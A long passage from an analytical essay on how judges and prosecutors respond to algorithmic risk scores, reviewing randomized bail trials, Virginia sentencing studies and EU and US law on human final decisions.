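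When shown the score, the judge imposed cash bail more often in cases where the formula recommended it, and granted signature bonds more often where it recommended those, though the second increase is small enough to be chance. The two shifts cancelled out, and Imai and colleagues report that the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. The total alone would therefore suggest that the score had no effect on the judge's decisions.

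### Counting errors that nobody can see

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the official's decisions select which cases get an outcome, or label.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the model would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see whether the officer or the model was right. It had no such record if the officer refused someone the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

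A bail judge can make two kinds of error. One is to grant a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and court records show these cases. The other is to impose cash bail on someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond, and no record shows those. Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, which the later papers updated, illustrate the gap:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
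|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues get round the gap by using the random assignment. Call someone "safe" if he would commit no new crime on a signature bond, and let G be the share of safe people. Nobody knows G, but because the court divided the cases at random, it should be the same in both groups apart from chance. Every safe person got either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so

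unnecessary cash bail, score hidden = G − 52.4%

unnecessary cash bail, score shown = G − 53.1%

When we subtract one from the other, G cancels out, so showing the score lowered unnecessary cash bail by 0.7 points whether G is 65% or 75%. The other error fell by 1.1 points, as the first row of the table shows. Together the errors fell by a little under 2 points.

That is well within the range of chance, since the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for age, charges and past record, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They call their estimates relatively precise, and the adjustment should narrow the margin somewhat, but a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of 3 or 4 points, which many courts would welcome. The analysis covers only about 40%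 of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

The method is valid only if the score affects the person's behaviour solely through the bail decision. It would fail if judges told people their scores and some of them behaved differently because of it. It also treats one unnecessary cash bail as being as bad as one new crime, unless the researcher chooses another weight. D'Amour points out that the two kinds of error can harm different people, as in lending, where a bad loan harms the lender and a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. In bail, a new crime harms its victim, while unnecessary cash bail harms the arrested person.

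A prosecutor's office could adapt this method to charging decisions, where a dismissed case never gets a verdict. Suppose it shows the dismissal score in a random 1,000 cases and hides it in another 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Charged, convicted | 420 | 410 |
| Charged, not convicted | 110 | 90 |
| Dismissed | 470 | 500 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of cases that would end in conviction if charged. When lawyers could see the score, 10 fewer cases ended in conviction, so they must have dismissed about 10 more winnable cases. They also brought 20 fewer charges that failed. The office could decide whether avoiding 20 failed prosecutions is worth losing 10 convictions, although it still wouldn't know which of the 500 dismissed cases were winnable.

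The calculation would be wrong if the score also affected what happened after charging. A trial lawyer who saw that a case had a high predicted chance of dismissal might offer a generous plea deal or prepare less. The office could reduce this risk by showing the score only to the lawyer who decides whether to charge.

### The recommendation without the judge

The formula never decided a case on its own in the Wisconsin trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out limits on how well it would have done. In the cases where the judge was not shown the scores, the formula advised cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released on signature bonds. Records show how these people behaved after release, so the researchers could see which of them the formula had misjudged.

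The uncertainty comes from 89 people for whom the formula advised a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. In these cases, the formula made 89 more errors than the judge if everyone would have committed a new crime under a signature bond, and 89 fewer if no one would have. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide (2 × 89/943). The cases in which the judge saw the scores help narrow this range, because the judge imposed cash bail against the formula's advice less often in those cases.

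Even with that much uncertainty, the formula did worse than the judge. Following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, and its total error rate for violent crime was significantly higher. The researchers then varied the weight given to an unnecessary cash bail, from 0.01 to 100 times that of a missed court date or new crime. The formula was not clearly better at any weight. The judge was clearly better when an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent crime.

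This result may be weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions than it appears. The formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, and the judge imposed it on about 25%. The recommendation combined all three risks, but the researchers checked it against one outcome at a time. If the formula recommended cash bail for someone because he often missed court, and he then committed no violent crime, the recommendation would count as an error in the analysis of violent crime. Only about 5% of people were linked to a new violent crime, so the formula, being stricter than the judge, was almost certain to look worse on that measure. A formula that used the same scores with a higher cutoff might have done better.

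The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and found it harsher than the judge too. The model had only the facts used in the risk score. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family and from the prosecutor about the arrest. Giving a newer model the same documents as the judge would be a fairer test of what a machine could do alone.

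Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the best rule was to show the score only when all the risks were high. Compared with never showing it, this rule would have lowered the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving courts risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. For the nonviolent group, the state wanted many low-risk people to be diverted, meaning sentenced without jail or prison time. It recommended diversion for those who scored below a cutoff, but judges made the final decision.

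Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with people who scored just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but courts diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

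The researchers then compared defendants who were eligible for scores with those who were not, before and after the state introduced the scores. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero, and the researchers had enough data to estimate it precisely. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out, much as they did in Wisconsin.

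Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, although it should do so even if total prison time stays the same. They examined several explanations. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against the idea that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend again. Another possibility is that the tool may have predicted reoffending poorly. Even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both the tool and their model could sort people into groups with higher and lower rates.

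The best-supported explanation is the leniency towards young defendants mentioned earlier, since they had high scores and were more likely to reoffend. If courts had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 53%. The actual increases were about a quarter as large, at 4 points and 12%.

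Stevenson and Doleac attribute this leniency to both judges and prosecutors, presumably because prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to showing how prosecutors use a score, but it doesn't separate the prosecutors' part from the judges'.

Across the state, the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened the racial gap in sentences, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

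The state allowed the sex-offence scores only to lengthen the recommended range, for people at higher risk. People just above the cutoff got sentences 34% longer than people just below it, but average sentences for sex offences fell after the scores were introduced, an effect nobody had planned. Many of the judges the researchers interviewed mentioned the risk of being blamed for releasing someone who reoffends, so a low score may have protected them from blame for a lighter sentence, as the lenient recommendations may have done in Kentucky.

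The scores influenced judges less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. An office that tested a ranked list of cases only in its first few months of use might therefore overestimate the list's lasting effect on prosecutors.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city also see a score and a recommendation to release or detain, and often override the recommendation. Angelova and colleagues asked whether those overrides improved on the algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because comparing misconduct rates alone would favor a judge who detains nearly everyone, even if she chooses badly. A judge who overrides the advice only because she wants to release more or fewer people will match the algorithm on this test, and she will do worse only if she chooses the wrong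 people to release.

The difficulty is again selective labels, since the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, which allows an estimate. The following numbers are invented:

1. **Find the missing rate.** Suppose 80% of all defendants have low scores. Three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of these low-score defendants, and the misconduct rates among those they release are 10%, 11% and 12%. The judges see similar people, so the rate seems to rise by one point for every extra 10% released. If a judge released all of them, it would be about 13%.
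2. **Compare at the same release rate.** An algorithm that released everyone with a low score and nobody else would release 80% of defendants, with 13% misconduct. A judge who also releases 80% overall, but chooses different people and gets 15%, has done 2 points worse.
3. **Repeat for every judge.** The researchers moved the cutoff up and down to match each judge's release rate, and then estimated the share of judges who beat the algorithm, allowing for chance.

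The weak point is the first step, which assumes that the trend continues among people whom even the most lenient judges detain. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in several other ways, and when they used a method that sets limits on the missing rate.

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. But 10% beat the algorithm, making decisions that were both fairer and more accurate.

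The difference between the better and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain people with low scores. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required treatment or counselling. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often, or in different parts of the range of scores. The two groups were similar in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

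In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance than the better ones to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what a person could afford to pay. These differences are plausible, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count 62 judges in the study, so the successful tenth is only about six people, and the best judges in another city might have little in common with them.

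Pressure to follow the advice did not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Many American district attorneys are elected too, so the influence of a ranked list in their offices might also rise before elections and fall afterwards.

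### What the pooled studies add

A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues found more hopeful results. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it combined 22 observational studies of risk tools and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. This means the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool than without one, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

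Suppose a court without a tool jails 40% of defendants. The odds of jail are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 0.63 gives 0.42, which is a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%. By the same kind of calculation, a reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a court would consider jailing 30% of defendants instead of 40% a major change.

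The better objection is that the studies are weak. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a risk tool often does so because it wants to jail fewer people, and it may change its bail rules or open a treatment programme in the same year. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the combined effect of these changes to the tool.

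Studies with stronger designs found smaller effects. In Wisconsin, showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 points, and in Virginia the recommendation changed the chance of incarceration by 6 points at the cutoff. Albright's estimate for Kentucky, reported above, was also about 6 points or slightly less. The Wisconsin figure averages over all cases and the others apply to people near a cutoff, so they are not directly comparable and their similarity is partly luck. Still, they make it hard to believe that a score alone reduces a jail's population by a quarter.

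These results fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that the effects are modest at most, though the two add that nobody can yet tell whether better tools would do more. They describe the Wisconsin trial as reasonably large. It is large enough for measuring the advice's influence but less so for measuring errors, because only a change of about 10 points or more would show up reliably in the raw counts.

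### Does discretion waste good advice or correct bad advice?

Some economists think officials waste much of the benefit algorithms offer. Their best-known evidence is a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as people with a 48% risk, apparently because they gave too much weight to the current charge. If judges can miss a serious risk because the charge is minor, a score that corrects for this is worth following, and the mid-Atlantic judges who did no better than chance were wasting it.

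The Wisconsin trial supports the opposite view. The judge avoided many unnecessary bail orders by refusing to impose cash bail on more than half of the people for whom the formula advised it. In Virginia, courts protected young people from a tool that counted their age against them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues set aside disagreements about how many people to release and tested only who was better at choosing them. The Wisconsin test included the formula's strictness. A judge could be right that a formula is too harsh and still be poor at picking the exceptions.

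Whether an override is a mistake also depends on the decision's goal. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicts, so an override that raises misconduct is a mistake by the legal standard. Sentencing has several legitimate goals, and an override there may serve one that the score ignores. On the present evidence, officials with discretion probably waste good advice when their task is to predict the same outcome as the tool, except for a skilled minority. When officials have different aims, the outcome the tool predicts is the wrong measure of their decisions.

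Charging looks more like sentencing in this respect. A prosecutor who departs from a score that predicts dismissal may be correcting one of her office's bad habits. The office would therefore have to judge her departures by something the model doesn't predict, such as convictions or a blind second reading of the file by an experienced colleague.

It would also be hard to tell which lawyers have good judgment. If a lawyer departs from the model's advice 50 times in a year and is right in half of those cases, the margin of error on that success rate is about 14 percentage points either way, so a good year and a bad one could look alike. An office with 20 lawyers could not rank them reliably on such figures and would be unwise to take discretion away from some of them on that basis. It would do better to pool the reasons that all its lawyers record for departing from the advice and check which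 reasons usually turn out to be good.

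## What the law requires of a human final decision

Designers who promise prosecutors the final decision are relying on a legal distinction as well as a practical one, because several legal systems apply looser rules to decisions made by a person. These systems differ in how much the person has to do, so a prosecutor who signs whatever the ranked list suggests might satisfy some of the rules and break others.

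### Europe's ban on decisions without a person

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, governs how police, prosecutors and other criminal justice authorities in the European Union use personal data. Member states must write its requirements into national law. Article 11 requires them to prohibit any decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects that person. A state can allow exceptions by law, but that law must include safeguards, at least the right to human intervention.

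If an office in an EU country adopted the dismissal checklist, the ban would not apply to the decision to charge or dismiss, as long as a lawyer read the file and made up her own mind. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the order of the list. If the man arrested after the bar fight ranked ninth, he would spend three more nights in jail without any lawyer deciding that he should.

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) is the official guidance on Article 11 from the EU's data protection advisory body at the time. Under its interpretation, "significantly" excludes only trivial effects, and three nights in jail are not trivial. But the office could answer that he would have spent those nights in jail without a list too, so the ranking only failed to help him. The wording of Article 11 doesn't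 settle whether the effect should be measured against what would have happened without the list.

The Working Party also wrote that human intervention must come from someone with the authority and ability to change the decision, who reviews all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. In its guidelines on the EU's general privacy rules, it warned that an organisation cannot avoid the ban by fabricating human involvement. A prosecutor who held people with low scores without opening their files would have the authority but would not have reviewed the data. These opinions are advisory, so a court could take a different view.

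### When a score counts as the decision

The leading case on who really decides is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

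The judges applied a similar ban in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The calculation also significantly affected the woman, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

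The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it, because the agency had made no decision. The bank would be unable to explain it either, since it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The result therefore depends on a finding of fact, and another court could find differently about another score. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often the banks' decisions agreed with the score. Banks might have turned down many of the same people without the score, for instance because their incomes were low.

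The rate alone therefore can't show that a score plays the "determining role" the judges described. A court would need a comparison with cases in which the score was hidden. The judgment also sets no threshold for how much influence is too much.

The reasoning in SCHUFA applies more readily to the order in which lawyers read files than to the charging decision. If lawyers stick to the list, a file misses early review because it ranks below the cut-off. Yet designers usually present the order as the harmless part.

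### From credit scores to criminal justice

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Datenschutz Hamburg's *Judgement also of ground-breaking importance for AI-based decisions* (2023), a press release from the city's data protection authority, describes the ruling as applicable to many AI systems. CIPL (2024), a policy centre that held workshops with industry leaders and policymakers, argues that courts should limit it to the facts of the case.

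The ruling is also difficult to apply to prosecutors because the judges interpreted the GDPR and not the Law Enforcement Directive. The two bans use similar words, so a court could apply the same reasoning to the directive, although the directive requires a legal effect to be "adverse". The judges also stressed that the case involved three parties. A prosecutor's office that runs its own checklist knows the weights and can explain them, which removes part of the reason for treating the score as a separate decision. That reason would apply again if the office bought scores from a company that kept its formula secret.

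Even when a score can be explained, the law does not necessarily require an explanation. Under the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) discusses a later ruling on what this means, from the case of an Austrian woman whose request to extend a mobile phone contract had failed. Article 14 of the directive, which lists what people can learn from criminal justice authorities about their data, does not include this information. The directive mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals, as one of the safeguards for automated decisions, and the Working Party urged states to write it into their laws.

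A person may also struggle to find out that a list exists. In *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues (2026) found that Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia all restricted people's rights over their data too broadly and lacked sufficiently detailed laws for processing large datasets. Their study was for European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns against excessive surveillance, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024. EU governments, however, describe the directive as successful in the Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025), and note approvingly that many authorities answer most requests within about a month.

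### The dismissal checklist under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates both the systems and their use. It counts any public authority competent to prosecute crimes as a law enforcement authority, so it covers prosecutors. Its strictest duties, apart from bans, apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires designers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

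Awareness is a modest requirement. Most of the German lawyers who rolled loaded dice knew the number was irrelevant, but it still affected the sentences they chose. An office could do much of what Article 14 calls for by training its lawyers about automation bias, without learning whether the training had any effect.

Whether the checklist is high-risk depends on Annex III of the Act. The law enforcement uses it lists include judging how reliable evidence is, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. The checklist does not weigh evidence or predict crime, so its classification depends mainly on whether it profiles people. The directive defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as reliability or behaviour.

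There are good arguments both for and against calling the checklist profiling. It takes points off for felony cases filed against the person in the past year and for a gang connection, and it assigns the total to a named person. But it predicts what a prosecutor will do with a case, whereas a credit score predicts what the borrower will do. An office could strengthen its argument that the checklist is not profiling by removing the two rows about the person, though this would make it somewhat less accurate. The Los Angeles list of people likely to return to the justice system would be a much clearer example of profiling if an EU office used one.

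The exemption in Article 6(3) would probably not help the office much. It covers some systems on the list in Annex III if they pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task, which sorting files for a lawyer to read seems to be. But it never applies to a system that profiles people. If the checklist does that, it is high-risk, and if it doesn't, it may not be on the list at all, so the office wouldn't need the exemption.

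The exemption might matter in countries where prosecutors belong to the judiciary. Annex III also includes systems that help a "judicial authority" research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A court would have to decide whether "judicial authority" includes prosecutors and whether sorting files counts as that kind of help.

A paper version of the checklist might fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and a clerk can add up the points by hand. The ban in Article 11 of the directive might not apply either, since it concerns automated processing. A lawyer would see the same total whether a clerk or a computer added it up, and it could influence her just as much.

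None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start for most Annex III systems in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027. The Council expects "complex legal questions" about how the Act and the directive interact. Even after the duties begin, outsiders will find it hard to check which tools prosecutors use, because the Act puts information about law enforcement systems in a non-public database, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues note.

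### Warnings on sentencing scores in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool with a secret formula. He argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because he could not check how the company had calculated them.

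The court upheld the sentence but set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they have to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning about five matters:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
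- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These cautions are sensible, but every defendant's report carries the same ones, so they can't show a judge which scores are wrong. In the flat-pricing experiments described earlier, a message shown only for the unusual flats helped people deviate from the model when it was wrong.

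The supreme court also noted the trial judge's explanation that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. A judge can sincerely believe this and be mistaken, because nobody can observe the sentence he would have given. The requirement to give independent reasons has a similar weakness, since a judge influenced by a score can usually find other facts to support the result.

### Decisions that courts rarely review

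*Loomis* concerned sentencing, where the defendant knew about the score, had a lawyer and could appeal. Decisions not to charge get much less scrutiny in the United States. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted the state to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support. The US Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court called the decision to prosecute "particularly ill-suited to judicial review".

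Someone facing charges can contest them in court. When a prosecutor drops a case, however, the arrested person has no reason to complain and the victim usually cannot make a court review the decision, so prosecutors seldom have to write reasons that a judge will read. If lawyers in an American office began dismissing cases because of their scores, outsiders would have few documents from which to tell. A man whose file waits near the bottom of the list also has no decision to appeal, as long as the wait stays within the legal deadline.

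A 2012 EU directive on victims' rights entitles victims to a review of a decision not to prosecute, normally by someone other than the person who made it. This review could reveal mistakes that prosecutors made by following a model's ranking, but only if the reviewer reads the file before seeing that ranking.

### Principles for prosecutors in the Americas

Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, proposes principles on behalf of the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a research body based in Chile. The principles are not binding, but they address prosecutors directly. Under them, AI may support prosecutors but never fully automate or replace decisions that the law assigns to them, such as charging. People must review the tools' output and correct it where necessary.

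The proposal is clearer than the AI Act about ranked lists. Under it, tools count as high-risk if they prioritise cases or guide decisions to dismiss them, whether or not they profile anyone. Both the dismissal checklist and the Zacatecas lists would therefore need strict controls. Offices would have to record the input data, the model version, the result, the human review and the final decision. Those are most of the records an office would need to measure how the scores influence decisions, if it also hid some scores at random.

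Pizarro Zúñiga doubts that a person's nominal presence protects rights. Many prosecutors in the region have so many cases that proper supervision is "limited or downright impractical", and they may lack the technical means to question the output. In Zacatecas, spending even ten minutes on each of the 300 listed files would take 50 hours a week. The law often forbids prosecutors to delegate decisions about closing cases, yet support staff make many of them. If no prosecutor really takes part, someone could challenge the decision's validity and might get it overturned, which would give final discretion some legal force.

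### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws on research to argue that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, though rules like these assume they can. The 41 policies he examined let government agencies use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them. He argues that this requirement makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets the agency and the tool's makers blame the official who made the final decision.

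The field studies partly support this. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse choices when they overrode the algorithm. But the judge in Dane County did better than the formula, so people can sometimes improve on a tool. Whether they do has to be tested in each office, which is close to what Green recommends. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the tool. A prosecutor's office would have to test the ranked list with some scores hidden before presenting its lawyers' discretion as a safeguard.

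The strongest reply is that people need someone to turn to when a tool gets their case wrong. Manchanda and colleagues call this recourse and argue that it always requires humans, including when a rule is sound but the data about the person are incorrect. They write that such errors should be rare but are not rare in criminal justice records, as their work in Harris County showed.

Recourse is easier for an official than oversight because the affected person points out the mistake. The official then only needs to check it and have the power to correct it, whereas an overseer has to notice on her own that one score among hundreds is wrong. Green's evidence is mostly about oversight, so he can be right about that while Manchanda and colleagues are right that offices still need people.

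But recourse works only if the affected person knows what the office has recorded about him. Suppose a clerk wrongly marks the bar fight as gang-related. The arrested man's total falls from 3 to 2, so he might miss early review. The lawyers never open his file, so they can't notice the mistake, and he doesn't know that the checklist exists. At booking, jail staff could show each arrested person the entries that affect his score and ask whether they are correct. Some people would lie, and a clerk would have to check objections quickly for the corrections to matter. Still, the man could report the wrong entry on Thursday night, before the office sorted the files.
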